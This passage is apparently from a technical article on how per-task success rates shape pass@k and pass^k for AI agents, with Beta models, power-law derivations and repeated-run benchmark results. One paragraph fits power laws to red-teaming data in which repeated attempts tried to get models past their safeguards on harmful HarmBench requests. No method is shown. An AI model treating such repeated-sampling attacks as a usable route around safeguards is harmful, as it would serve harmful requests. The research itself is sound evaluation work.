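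The formula also works in reverse, because an average and a between-task share together determine exactly one Beta. If the share is above one half, α + β is below 1, so α and β are both below 1 and the curve is U-shaped whatever the average. Many measured shares are that high. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, five times with each of two prompts, and found shares from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. Mustahsan and colleagues found shares from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of answering questions from several documents. A Beta with an average of 0.5 and a share of 0.74 has a pass@8 of about 0.66 and a pass^8 of about 0.34, so it falls between the two-group benchmarks in the table.

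Zhou and colleagues' raw results support the same conclusion. On average across the models, 79.7% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. With an average success rate of 0.5, the uniform distribution would produce 33% and Beta(0.5, 0.5) 49%. The comparison is rough because an average success rate closer to 0 or 1 raises this percentage by itself. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.3, below the 0.6 to 1.0 common in work on pass@k, and Zhou and colleagues caution that their results may not hold at higher temperatures.

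A Beta distribution gives no task a p of exactly 0 or 1, so its pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) therefore adds a separate group of tasks with a p of exactly 0, which the model cannot solve. If that group makes up a tenth of the benchmark, both metrics are nine tenths of what the Beta alone would give.

These formulas describe an unlimited pool of tasks, and a real benchmark is at best a sample from one. Milletarì and Kundu drew 20 success probabilities from the uniform distribution and simulated 20 attempts at each task. The average was 0.4825 instead of 0.5. Pass^8 is less stable. Even if an evaluator knew every p exactly, the pass^8 of such a 20-task benchmark would typically differ from the pool's 0.111 by about 0.05, because it depends mostly on how many tasks happen to have p near 1.

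### When two groups look capable and unreliable

At k = 8, the benchmark with groups at 0.1 and 0.9 has a slightly narrower gap than the U-shaped one. At k = 20, it has a wider gap.

| Benchmark | pass@20 | pass^20 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.905 |
| U-shaped, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.749 |
| Two groups, 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.939 | 0.061 | 0.878 |
| Two groups, 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.591 | 0.409 | 0.182 |

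From k = 10 onwards, the U-shaped benchmark has a smaller gap than the 0.1 and 0.9 benchmark. Some of its tasks have success rates so close to 0 or 1 that 20 attempts nearly always all succeed or all fail, whereas every task on the 0.1 and 0.9 benchmark has a good chance of producing a mix of successes and failures.

The agent gets half of the tasks right nine times out of ten, but someone who saw only its pass@20 of 0.939 and pass^20 of 0.061 might conclude that it can do almost everything and can be relied on for almost nothing. The easy group contributes 0.5 to pass@20, the most it can. The hard group adds 0.439, although the agent fails nine out of ten attempts there, because 20 attempts usually include a success or two. Pass^20 comes entirely from the easy group, and it is low because 20 attempts at a task with a p of 0.9 usually include a failure or two.

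With groups at 0.01 and 0.99, the same number of attempts gives a much milder picture. Most hard tasks remain unsolved after 20 attempts, and the agent solves most easy tasks every time. For groups at a distance ε from 0 and from 1, the gap is

1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k

and for small ε it passes one half when k is about 0.7/ε. That takes 7 attempts when ε is 0.1 and 69 when ε is 0.01.

So when tasks fall into two groups, one with low success rates and one with high, an agent has a high pass@k and a low pass^k only if those rates are some distance from 0 and 1 and k is large enough for the rare successes and rare failures to appear. Even then, the split narrows the gap between the two metrics, because the gap shrinks as success rates spread out around a fixed average. If every task had a success rate of 0.5, pass@20 would be within a millionth of 1 and pass^20 would be about one in a million.

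*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports scores like these on a benchmark of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of attempts, solved 85% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, and solved 9% of them all 20 times. These three numbers alone are not enough to tell whether the tasks' success rates fall into groups or spread out smoothly.

For small k, two groups of tasks and a smooth spread of success rates can give identical scores. Two equal groups with p of about 0.211 and 0.789 have exactly the same pass@k and pass^k as the uniform distribution at k = 1, 2 and 3. At k = 8, pass^8 is 0.075 for the groups and 0.111 for the uniform distribution, and at k = 20 the values are 0.004 and 0.048. The two values of p come from Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which replaces an integral with a sum over a few well-chosen points. Singh and Singh use it with more groups to match the uniform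 distribution on every possible success count in 64 runs, although with enough attempts the chance that all of them fail shrinks far faster for the groups.

### A three-group benchmark at ten attempts

Real benchmarks seldom split evenly around an average of 0.5. Suppose an agent's success rate, p, is 0.95 on 20% of the tasks, 0.3 on another 60%, and 0.02 on the remaining 20%. The table shows how much each group adds to the benchmark's scores at k = 10. Each entry is the group's own score multiplied by its share of the tasks.

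| Group | Share of tasks | p | Adds to pass@1 | Adds to pass@10 | Adds to pass^10 | Adds to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| Middle | 60% | 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.583 | 0.000 | 0.583 |
| Hard | 20% | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.037 | 0.000 | 0.037 |
| Whole benchmark | 100% | | 0.374 | 0.820 | 0.120 | 0.700 |

The easy and middle groups contribute almost equally to pass@1 but very differently to pass@10 and pass^10. The middle group accounts for 71% of pass@10, because ten attempts at a task with p = 0.3 include at least one success 97% of the time. It adds only about 0.000004 to pass^10, because the probability of ten successes in a row on such a task is about six in a million. The easy group accounts for practically all of pass^10.

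Applying the pooled formula to the average of 0.374 gives a pass@10 of 0.991 and a pass^10 of 0.00005. Both are wrong because the formula treats every task as having the average p. The pass@10 is 17 percentage points too high because some tasks have a p as low as 0.02, and the pass^10 is too low by a factor of more than 2,000 because others have a p of 0.95. On those others, a fifth of the tasks, the agent has a 60% chance of completing ten attempts without a failure, but a developer who trusted the pooled pass^10 would conclude that it is unfit for any repeated work.

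The same table can tell a developer which improvements each metric would register:

- Raising the middle group from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts pass@1 by 12 points, to 0.494. Pass@10 rises by less than 2 points, because nearly all of those tasks already had a success in ten attempts, and pass^10 by less than a tenth of a point.
- Raising the easy group from 0.95 to 0.99 adds less than 1 point to pass@1 and nothing visible to pass@10, but it lifts pass^10 from 0.120 to 0.181.
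- Raising the hard group from 0.02 to 0.1 adds 1.6 points to pass@1 and 9 points to pass@10, and leaves pass^10 where it was.

The largest change in the average therefore has the smallest effect on pass@k and pass^k.

Using the spread as well as the average removes much of the pooled formula's error, but not all of it. This benchmark has a spread σ² of 0.095, which is 40% of its total variance. The Beta distribution with the same average and spread has an α of about 0.55 and a β of about 0.92. It gives a pass@10 of 0.772 and a pass^10 of 0.063, while the true values are 0.820 and 0.120. Its pass^10 is about half the true value because a fifth of the benchmark's tasks have a success rate of exactly 0.95, whereas the Beta distribution spreads the strong tasks over a range of success rates.

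Combining several Betas, one for each cluster of tasks, gives more flexibility. Tironi and colleagues allow up to four. Each metric is then the sum of the components' closed forms, weighted by their shares of the tasks, just as the three rows of the table add up to the last. In the limit of large α + β, a component becomes a group in which every task has the same p.

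## How the tails of the distribution control large k

As k grows, tasks of middling difficulty stop affecting how far pass@k falls below 1 or how far pass^k stays above 0. At k = 100, any task with a success probability p between 0.03 and 0.97 has a pass@k above 0.95 and a pass^k below 0.05. The tasks in the lower tail, with p close to 0, still hold pass@k down, and those in the upper tail, with p close to 1, still hold pass^k up.

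A hard task with success rate p affects pass@k mainly when k is around 1/p. For small p, the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, is close to e^(−kp), which depends only on kp. The chance of at least one success is about 10% at k = 0.1/p, 63% at k = 1/p and 95% at k = 3/p. For a task with p = 0.001, most of this rise happens between 100 and 3,000 attempts.

As k grows, an easy task's contribution to pass^k shrinks on the same schedule, with the failure probability 1 − p in place of p. The probability that all k attempts succeed is about 90% at k = 0.1/(1 − p), 37% at k = 1/(1 − p) and 5% at k = 3/(1 − p). For example, a task that an agent fails once in 1,000 attempts still counts almost fully towards pass^100 but hardly at all towards pass^3,000.

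### A power law made of exponentials

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured pass@k, which they call coverage, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. Some weak models improved greatly with more samples. Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of a set of problems from the MATH benchmark with one sample and 57% with 10,000. With the same increase in samples, Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

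For most models and benchmarks, pass@k was close to exp(a·k^b), with a and b both negative, so −log(pass@k) falls as a power of k. When pass@k is near 1, −log(pass@k) nearly equals 1 − pass@k, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts, so that share also falls approximately as a power of k. Some curves did not fit this form well. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct clearly departed from it on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proof problems.

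The power law is puzzling because the chance that all attempts fail decreases exponentially for each task, yet the average of these chances across tasks decreases much more slowly. For a task with a p of 0.01, every 69 further attempts halve this chance. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.3, each halving of the unsolved share requires multiplying the total number of attempts by about ten.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* attributes the slow fall in the unsolved share to the hardest tasks. Suppose that half of a benchmark's tasks have a p of 0.1, a quarter have a p of 0.01, an eighth have a p of 0.001, and so on indefinitely. The unsolved share is 0.649 after 10 attempts, 0.329 after 100, 0.165 after 1,000 and 0.082 after 10,000. By 1,000 attempts, the agent has solved nearly all the tasks in the first two groups, many in the third and few of the rest. Each tenfold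 increase in k lets the agent solve much of the next group, which is half as large, so the unsolved share roughly halves. Each group's failure chance falls exponentially, but the overall unsolved share falls more slowly because there is always a harder group whose failure chance has barely started to fall.

### The lower tail sets the exponent

The same thing happens with a smooth distribution. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of the success probabilities behaves as C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. The power law then follows in four steps:

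1. The unsolved share, 1 − pass@k, is the integral of (1 − p)^k times the density, from 0 to 1.
2. For large k, only values of p up to a few multiples of 1/k contribute. There, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp) and the density is close to C·p^(b−1).
3. Substituting z = kp turns the integral into C·k^(−b) times the integral of e^(−z)·z^(b−1) from 0 to infinity.
4. That last integral is the definition of the Gamma function, Γ(b).

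Hence, for large k:

1 − pass@k ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) uses this substitution, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* gives a longer proof that tracks the errors. Integrating the density shows that the share of tasks with p below some small x is C·x^b/b, so b sets how quickly that share shrinks as x falls. With b = 0.3, dividing x by ten only halves the share, as in the example with the endless groups.

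The paper also proves the converse. If −log(pass@k) falls as A·k^(−b), then the density near 0 must behave as A/Γ(b) times p^(b−1). This requires that no group of tasks sits at exactly 0 and that the density is continuous near 0, without wild oscillations. (The endless groups have no density, so they fall outside the theorem. Their unsolved share wobbles around a power law by a few per cent.)

Some distributions give no power law. If every task has the same p, the unsolved share falls exponentially. It also falls exponentially, apart from a factor of about 1/k, if p is uniform between some positive minimum and 1, because even the hardest tasks are likely to be solved after enough attempts. If p is uniform from 0 to 1, the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1), and any continuous density with a positive value at 0 has the same exponent of 1. For a Beta distribution, the exponent is α. β affects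 only the constant, Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), so adding easy tasks does not change the exponent.

A real benchmark can follow a power law only over a limited range of k. It has finitely many tasks, so there is a smallest nonzero success rate, p. Once k is well past 1/p, the curve either falls exponentially or has levelled off.

The paper tested the explanation on two sets of data. The first covered seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 MATH problems. The fitted exponents rose with model size from 0.194 to 0.370, so ten times as many attempts cut −log(pass@k) by about 36% for the smallest model and 57% for the largest. The second came from Hughes and colleagues (2024), who had tried to get AI models to comply with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. In this data, "success" means that an attempt got past the model's safeguards. The exponents for six commercial models ranged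 from 0.256 to 0.492. The power law failed for a seventh model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had no lower tail because every request succeeded within the sampling budget.

Two features of these data limit what we can infer from the exponents. Hughes and colleagues sampled in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, so their attempts were not a fixed number of independent trials. The theorem also describes values of k large enough that pass@k is near 1, and the smallest Pythia model never reached that range, with a fitted pass@10,000 of only about 0.26. An exponent fitted to such a curve summarises the observed range and may differ from the one that holds as p approaches 0.

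Brown and colleagues noticed that models of the same family have coverage curves of similar shape when k is on a logarithmic axis, with the better models' curves shifted to the left. A hard task's contribution depends only on kp, so if every small p were ten times larger, a model would need a tenth of the attempts for the same coverage, and its curve would shift left without changing shape. The Pythia curves can only roughly fit this pattern, because a pure shift would leave the exponent unchanged, and the fitted exponent nearly doubles from the smallest model to the largest.

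### A rival explanation

Levi fitted a Beta model to the coverage curves and found a lower-tail exponent of about 0.35. But a second model, in which every task has the same p, also matched the curves well at large k. It assumes that successive attempts become less and less independent, so that k attempts are equivalent to only 1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ) independent ones, where κ is fitted to the data. The shape of a pass@k curve is therefore not enough to show that the tasks differ.

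The way Brown and colleagues collected the data favours the explanation that success rates differ between tasks. They generated every sample separately from the same prompt and settings, so one attempt could not influence the next. With independent attempts, the success counts they report for single problems could not arise if every problem had the same p. Of 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 84 correctly in at least 75% of samples and 5 in at most 10%. Levi presents the correlated model only as an effective description of the curves.

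Plots of single problems are weaker evidence of independence between attempts than they look. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* shows the estimated failure chance falling exponentially with k on each problem, as independence predicts. However, the standard estimator uses only the number of successes, not their order, so for k well below the number of samples it would give a nearly exponential curve even if the attempts had influenced one another.

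### The upper tail and pass^k

The theorem concerns pass@k, but exchanging success and failure gives a matching result for pass^k. Pass^k is the integral of p^k times the density. Writing q for the failure probability 1 − p turns p^k into (1 − q)^k, which is the integral from the previous derivation with q in place of p. So if the density near p = 1 behaves as D·(1 − p)^(d−1), with D and d positive, then for large k:

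pass^k ≈ D·Γ(d)·k^(−d)

For a Beta distribution, d equals β and the constant is Γ(α + β)/Γ(α). On the U-shaped benchmark, Beta(0.5, 0.5), pass^k is therefore close to 0.564/√k. It is about 0.056 at k = 100, and quadrupling k halves it. If every task had a p of 0.5, pass^100 would be about 10^(−30).

Without an upper tail, pass^k falls exponentially, since it cannot exceed the k-th power of the largest p on the benchmark. Many weak models have no upper tail. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* lowered the upper limit of p when fitting the distributions for its two sets of data, because most of those distributions ended at values such as 0.01 or 0.1. If a model's largest p is 0.1, its pass^5 is at most 0.00001, even if it can solve most of the benchmark with 10,000 samples.

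The two exponents are separate properties of a benchmark. An agent can have many nearly hopeless tasks and no nearly certain ones, or the reverse. The shortfall of the gap from 1 is the sum of the unsolved share and pass^k, so for large k:

1 − gap ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b) + D·Γ(d)·k^(−d)

The term with the smaller exponent eventually dominates. If b is 0.3 and d is 2, increasing the number of attempts tenfold halves the first term and divides the second by 100. In this case, almost all of the remaining shortfall at large k comes from tasks the agent has never solved.

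### Tasks at exactly 0 or 1

If a share z of the tasks has a p of exactly 0, pass@k can approach 1 − z but never exceed it. If a share s has a p of exactly 1, pass^k never falls below s, so the gap can't exceed 1 − z − s. Impossible tasks also keep the total unsolved share, 1 − pass@k, from following a pure power law, because it levels off at z instead of falling to 0. The share of solvable tasks still unsolved can follow one. Levi's model includes such a limit on pass@k.

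Brown and colleagues note that a language model that gives every sequence of tokens some chance will, in principle, solve every task with unlimited samples. In practice, sampling settings can give some sequences no chance. On CodeContests, they sampled with a "top-p" of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, so some programs could not appear. They also limited formal proofs to 200 tokens, so a theorem whose shortest proof is longer would have a p of exactly 0.

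All eight Pythia models failed on every CodeContests problem in 10,000 samples. The success rate p may still have been above 0, since a task with p = 0.0003 would also produce no success in 10,000 attempts about 5% of the time. The difference between such a task and an impossible one is negligible only while k is far below 1/p. At p = 0.0003, pass@k is about 3% at k = 100 but 26% at k = 1,000, whereas an impossible task stays at 0. If p is one in a million, pass@k is only 0.1% even at k = 1,000.

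Faulty grading can also put a task at the bottom of the distribution. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 127 of the 128 GSM8K problems at least once in 10,000 samples. The exception was a question about average losses on horse races, for which the answer key lists $3 instead of the correct $3.50. The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the incorrect $3 in at least three samples, so its pass@k on this problem was higher because of wrong answers.

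At the upper end of the distribution, an unreliable grader can keep a task's p below 1. Brown and colleagues found 34 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of software issues, whose tests sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same solution. For 30 of them, this happened even with the reference solution. If such a test passed a correct solution 95% of the time, an agent that always wrote that solution would have a pass^100 of about 0.006 and a pass@100 of practically 1. Brown and colleagues reduced this noise by running the tests 11 times on each affected problem and taking the majority result. Measuring pass^k at large k requires a precaution of this kind, because a small rate of grading errors can remove the entire upper tail.

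### An average of 0.1 with a long lower tail

Beta(0.2, 1.8) has an average of 0.1 and many hard tasks. About 46% of its tasks have a p below 0.01, 29% below 0.001, and 7% below one in a million. Only 5% have a p above 0.5, and 0.2% above 0.9.

The table compares it with a two-group benchmark that has the same average and the same spread, 0.03, but no tail near 0. In that benchmark, p is 0.6 for 10.7% of the tasks and 0.04 for the other 89.3%. The pooled formula treats every task as having a p of 0.1.

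| k | pass@k, Beta | pass@k, two groups | pass@k, pooled formula | pass^k, Beta | pass^k, two groups | pass^k, pooled formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.340 | 0.406 | 0.651 | 0.0031 | 0.00065 | 10^(−10) |
| 100 | 0.574 | 0.985 | 0.99997 | 0.000054 | 7 × 10^(−24) | 10^(−100) |
| 1,000 | 0.730 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0000009 | below 10^(−200) | 10^(−1000) |

At two attempts, the Beta and two-group benchmarks have identical scores, because those scores depend only on the average and spread of the success rates. At ten attempts, their pass@k values are still fairly close. By 100 attempts, the agent has solved nearly every task on the two-group benchmark but only 57% of those on the Beta benchmark. This difference can't be predicted from the average and spread.

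In the Beta columns, the lower-tail exponent is 0.2, so the unsolved share is about 1.07·k^(−0.2), and halving it takes 32 times as many attempts. The agent needs about 45 attempts per task to solve half of the tasks, 1,460 to solve three quarters and 143,000 to solve 90%. The upper-tail exponent is 1.8, so pass^k falls by a factor of about 63 for each tenfold increase in k.

Pass^10 is only 0.0031, but that is 31 million times the pooled value of 10^(−10). The 5% of tasks with a p above 0.5 account for more than 99% of pass^10. At k = 100, the gap is 0.574, almost the same as pass@100, because pass^100 is close to zero. If every task had a p of 0.1, the gap would be nearly 1. A long lower tail therefore narrows the gap at a fixed average, although it can look like the cause of the gap when pass@k rises slowly and pass^k is near zero.

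The later gains in pass@k are also hard to use without a checker. When k is near 1/p, typically only one or two of the agent's k attempts are correct. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They then chose one answer from the samples without using the answer key, either by majority vote or with a reward model, which is trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

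### What "heavy-tailed" means for a probability

The number of attempts that a randomly chosen task needs until its first success can have a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are unusually common. This number exceeds k with probability 1 − pass@k, so its distribution has a power-law tail when the density of success probabilities follows a power law near 0. The success probability itself cannot have a heavy tail in this sense, because it cannot exceed 1.

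The tail can be so heavy that the average number of attempts needed to solve a task is infinite. A task with success probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. If the density of p behaves as C·p^(b−1) near zero, the mean of 1/p is infinite when b is 1 or less, because the hardest tasks are not rare enough to offset the number of attempts they need. Meir and colleagues describe an exponent below 1 as the common case for language models. On Beta(0.2, 1.8), half of the tasks are solved within 45 attempts, yet the mean is infinite. On a finite benchmark of solvable tasks, the mean is finite, but a few of the hardest tasks can account for most of it.

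If an agent has a fixed budget of attempts for a large pool of tasks and works on each task until it solves it, it eventually meets one that uses up most of the budget. Meir and colleagues show that when b is below 1, the number of tasks it solves grows only as the budget to the power b. With b = 0.2, ten times the budget solves about 1.6 times as many tasks.

They propose that the agent instead make one attempt at each task, whether or not it succeeds, and return to the failed tasks only after trying all the others. They prove that when the pool is unlimited, no other fixed or random schedule for moving on needs fewer attempts per solved task on average. With success rates distributed as Beta(0.2, 1.8), fresh tasks have an average success rate of 0.1, so the agent would solve an average of one task per ten attempts while fresh tasks remained. In a finite pool, the agent retries failed tasks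 from the second round onwards, and its average success rate on those tasks is lower.

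## What repeated runs of AI agents show

The open model Qwen3.8-27B attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. It solved 38 tasks in every run, 54 in none, and the other 415 in only some runs. Its pass@1 was 51.7%. From that average, the pooled formula gives a pass@20 of more than 99.9999% and a pass^20 of about 0.0002%. If the formula were right, the model would be expected to solve only about one task in all 20 runs across a thousand benchmarks of this size.

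The tasks come from Thinkingbox-Bench, the benchmark used in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They cover retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated user, follows a written company policy and changes records with software tools. Every attempt starts from the same records. The grader compares the final database with the one correct outcome and fails the attempt if any record is wrong, missing or extra. On 30 tasks, it also checks the agent's final reply. Each of 18 models made 10,140 attempts.

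The simulated user is a language model, so its wording changes between runs. A task's success probability p on this benchmark therefore averages over variation in both the user's wording and the agent's choices.

### Counting the tasks solved every time

Qwen3.8-27B solved 38 of 507 tasks (7.5%) in all 20 runs, but the paper reports its pass^20 as 10.93%. With 20 runs per task, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks solved in every run. The paper instead averages the 20th power of each task's observed success rate, so a task solved in 19 of 20 runs counts for 0.95^20, or 0.36, and one solved in 18 runs counts for 0.12. Grok-4.3 therefore has a reported pass^20 of 0.72% even though it solved no task in all 20 runs. The paper describes its plug-in estimator as biased but uses it because it can still separate models on tasks that they rarely solve.

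Claude Opus 5's reported figure does not seem to follow this definition. It is 47.53%, which is the share of tasks the model solved in every run (241 of 507). The plug-in estimate would almost certainly be higher, because even one task with 19 successes among the 160 with mixed results would raise it. GPT-5.4's reported figure is 30.62%, although the model solved only 128 tasks (25.2%) in every run. The published comparison therefore understates Opus 5's lead. From here on, pass^20 means the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs.

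### Similar averages, different spreads

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same pass@1, at 66.5% and 65.4%. But the number of tasks solved in all 20 runs was 113 higher for Opus 5, and the number failed in all 20 was 61 higher (106 against 45). The gap between pass@20 and pass^20 is 32 percentage points for Opus 5 and 66 for GPT-5.4.

The paper's standard errors show how much p differs between tasks. The standard error of pass@1 over 507 tasks is the standard deviation of the tasks' measured success rates divided by √507. For Opus 5 it is 1.91 percentage points, so the variance of the measured rates is 0.0191² × 507 = 0.185. About 0.002 of this is chance variation from estimating each p with 20 runs, so the variance of p itself, σ², is 0.183. The same calculation gives a σ² of 0.130 for GPT-5.4.

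The table gives results for six of the models. The last column is the estimated chance that one of two runs of the same task succeeds and the other fails, which equals the gap at k = 2.

| Model | pass@1 | Spread σ² | pass@20 | pass^20 | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 0.183 | 79.1% | 47.5% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 0.130 | 91.1% | 25.2% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 0.140 | 88.6% | 20.1% | 20% |
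| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 0.207 | 71.0% | 45.6% | 7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 0.115 | 93.9% | 13.4% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 0.117 | 89.3% | 7.5% | 27% |

Sonnet 4.6, Astra and Kimi-K3 are within two points of each other on pass@1. Of the three, Astra has the largest spread in success rate between tasks, the highest pass^20 and the lowest pass@20. Kimi-K3 has the smallest spread, the lowest pass^20 and the highest pass@20. Theory predicts this pattern when average success rates are equal.

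A ranking by pass@20 can reverse a ranking by pass@1. GPT-5.2's pass@1 was 12 points lower than Astra's, but its pass@20 was 14 points higher.

The average and the spread together predict most of these results. For all six models, a Beta distribution with the model's average and spread predicts pass@20 to within about 1.5 percentage points. It predicts pass^20 almost exactly for Astra and overestimates it by 2 to 7 points for the other five. The pooled formula gives all six models a pass@20 of nearly 100% and a pass^20 below 0.03%.

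Technical failures may explain part of the shortfall in pass^20, because the benchmark counts an error in the model's interface as a failed attempt. The paper's audit of the simulated user found technical errors in 63 of 9,157 conversations (0.7%). At that rate, an agent that would otherwise always solve a task has a 13% chance of failing it at least once in 20 runs.

Most of the spread in success rate comes from differences between tasks in the same business area. Opus 5's pass@1 ranges from 50% on travel tasks to 81% on retail tasks, but differences between the five areas account for only about 5% of its σ². Applying the pooled formula to each area separately and averaging the results would predict a pass^20 of 0.3%, while the measured value is 47.5%.

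### The same pattern in security and banking

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on repairing software. Each of the 250 tasks is a real open-source code repository into which the researchers inserted security flaws. The agent has an hour to find and fix the flaws without being told their type, location or number. A repair passes if it blocks the researchers' exploits and the software's existing functions still work. Each agent made four attempts per task.

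GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and had mixed results on 44. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four on 132 and had mixed results on 66. The paper reports pass@4 but not pass^4, which follows from the counts:

- Astra has a pass@4 of 72.8% and a pass^4 of 55.2%, a gap of 17.6 points.
- Opus 5.5 has a pass@4 of 79.2% and a pass^4 of 52.8%, a gap of 26.4 points.

Opus 5.5 had the higher pass@1 (67.1% against 64.2%), but its advantage came from tasks it solved in only some runs. The two agents' pass^4 results differ by six tasks, too few to rank them on reliability. The number of tasks with mixed results differs by 22, which is better evidence that Opus 5.5 gains more from retries.

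The cheapest agent tested, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained even more from repeated attempts. Its pass@1 was 57.6%, but it solved 184 tasks at least once, two more than Astra. It solved only 92 of them in all four attempts, 46 fewer than Astra.

*Bank-World* reports results for a similar pair of agents on its 25 multi-turn tasks, in which a simulated bank employee supplies information, approves payments and changes instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 44.0% of attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 42.5%. Over eight attempts per task, Opus 5.5 always solved 2 tasks and never solved 7, while Sol always solved 5 and never solved 11. Subtracting the square of the average success rate from pass^2 gives the variance in success rate between tasks, which is about 0.10 for Opus 5.5 and 0.18 for Sol.

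Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7, each succeeded in 73 of 200 attempts on these tasks. Grok had mixed results on 22 tasks and failed every attempt at the other 3. Gemini had mixed results on 18, failed every attempt at 6 and solved 1 every time. Grok's estimated spread is 0.03, about 12% of its total variance, so it comes closer than any other agent in this section to having the same success rate on every task. Its pass@8 is 88%, the highest of the four models, and its pass^8 is 0.

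The contrast in pass^8 is even sharper on the 25 single-turn tasks, in which the agent receives one assignment and no further messages from the user. Gemini and Sol have similar pass@8, at 76% and 80%, but Gemini's pass^8 is 0% and Sol's is 32%. The spread in success rates between tasks does not explain all of this difference, because Sol also succeeded in 55.0% of attempts and Gemini in only 38.5%. If the spread were equal, the agent with the higher average success rate would usually still have the higher pass^8.

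### Two peaks in coding results

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports eight runs of a coding agent, built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, on each of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified. The agent succeeded in 68% of runs. It solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none, so 70% of the tasks gave the same result every time. Its pass^8 was 51% and its pass@8 was 81%. The pooled formula, which applies the 68% success rate to every task, gives a pass^8 of 5% and a pass@8 of 99.99%.

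A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded in 34% of runs on the same tasks. It solved 14 tasks in every run and 65 in none, leaving 71 with mixed results, compared with 45 for the larger model. The total variance μ(1 − μ) is almost the same for both models, 0.224 for the smaller and 0.218 for the larger, because their success rates of 34% and 68% are about equally far from 50%. But more of the smaller model's variance comes from differences between runs of the same task, so its gap between pass@k and pass^k at k = 8 is wider, 47 points compared with 30.

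A limit on run length may contribute to this difference. The researchers stopped every run after 100 steps, and 48% of the smaller model's runs reached that limit, compared with 8% of the larger model's. If an agent typically needs about 100 steps for a task, it will finish in time in only some runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran their agents ten times on all 500 tasks of the same benchmark. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, had a pass@1 of 34.4% with the R2E-Gym scaffold. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%, a gap of 37.4 points. Devstral-2, with the researchers' minimal scaffold, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, a gap of 27.1 points. The two total variances are again close, at 0.226 and 0.232, so Devstral-2's narrower gap reflects a larger spread in success rate between tasks.

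The paper's introduction and conclusion give 24.9 points as the largest gap between best and worst cases. According to the detailed results, this figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, which Devstral-2 achieved with R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The largest gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is at least 37.4 points, the figure for DeepSWE-preview. Devstral-2's pass@1 in the configuration with the largest gain was 35.4%, about the same as DeepSWE-preview's with R2E-Gym, but its pass@5 was 60.3%, more than 7 points higher than DeepSWE-preview's.

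A benchmark score can be stable from one run to the next even when many individual results change, because most of the changes cancel out across many tasks. DeepSWE-preview's score on the full 500-task benchmark had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across the ten runs. Yet on average, 37% of the tasks had both a success and a failure within a set of five runs.

Differences in success rate between tasks make the overall score even more stable. If every task had a p of 0.344, the standard deviation of a single run's score would be √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points. For Devstral-2 with the minimal scaffold, the same calculation gives 2.2 points, and the observed value was 1.1. With only ten runs, the observed values could be off by about a quarter, but both are lower than calculated, as expected when success rates differ between tasks.

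### Why some tasks give mixed results

Repeated runs of the same task diverge almost immediately. With the minimal scaffold, two runs of DeepSWE-preview typically diverged at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature 0. But most tasks in Shen and colleagues' test had the same outcome in all eight runs, so differences in wording often don't change the outcome.

To find where failed runs went wrong, Shen and colleagues took 47 failed runs on tasks that the larger model had solved in two to six of its eight runs. They restored the software to its state at many points in each run, let the agent continue repeatedly from each point, and counted how often it succeeded. In a failed run, the chance of success starts at the task's p and falls to 0 by the end.

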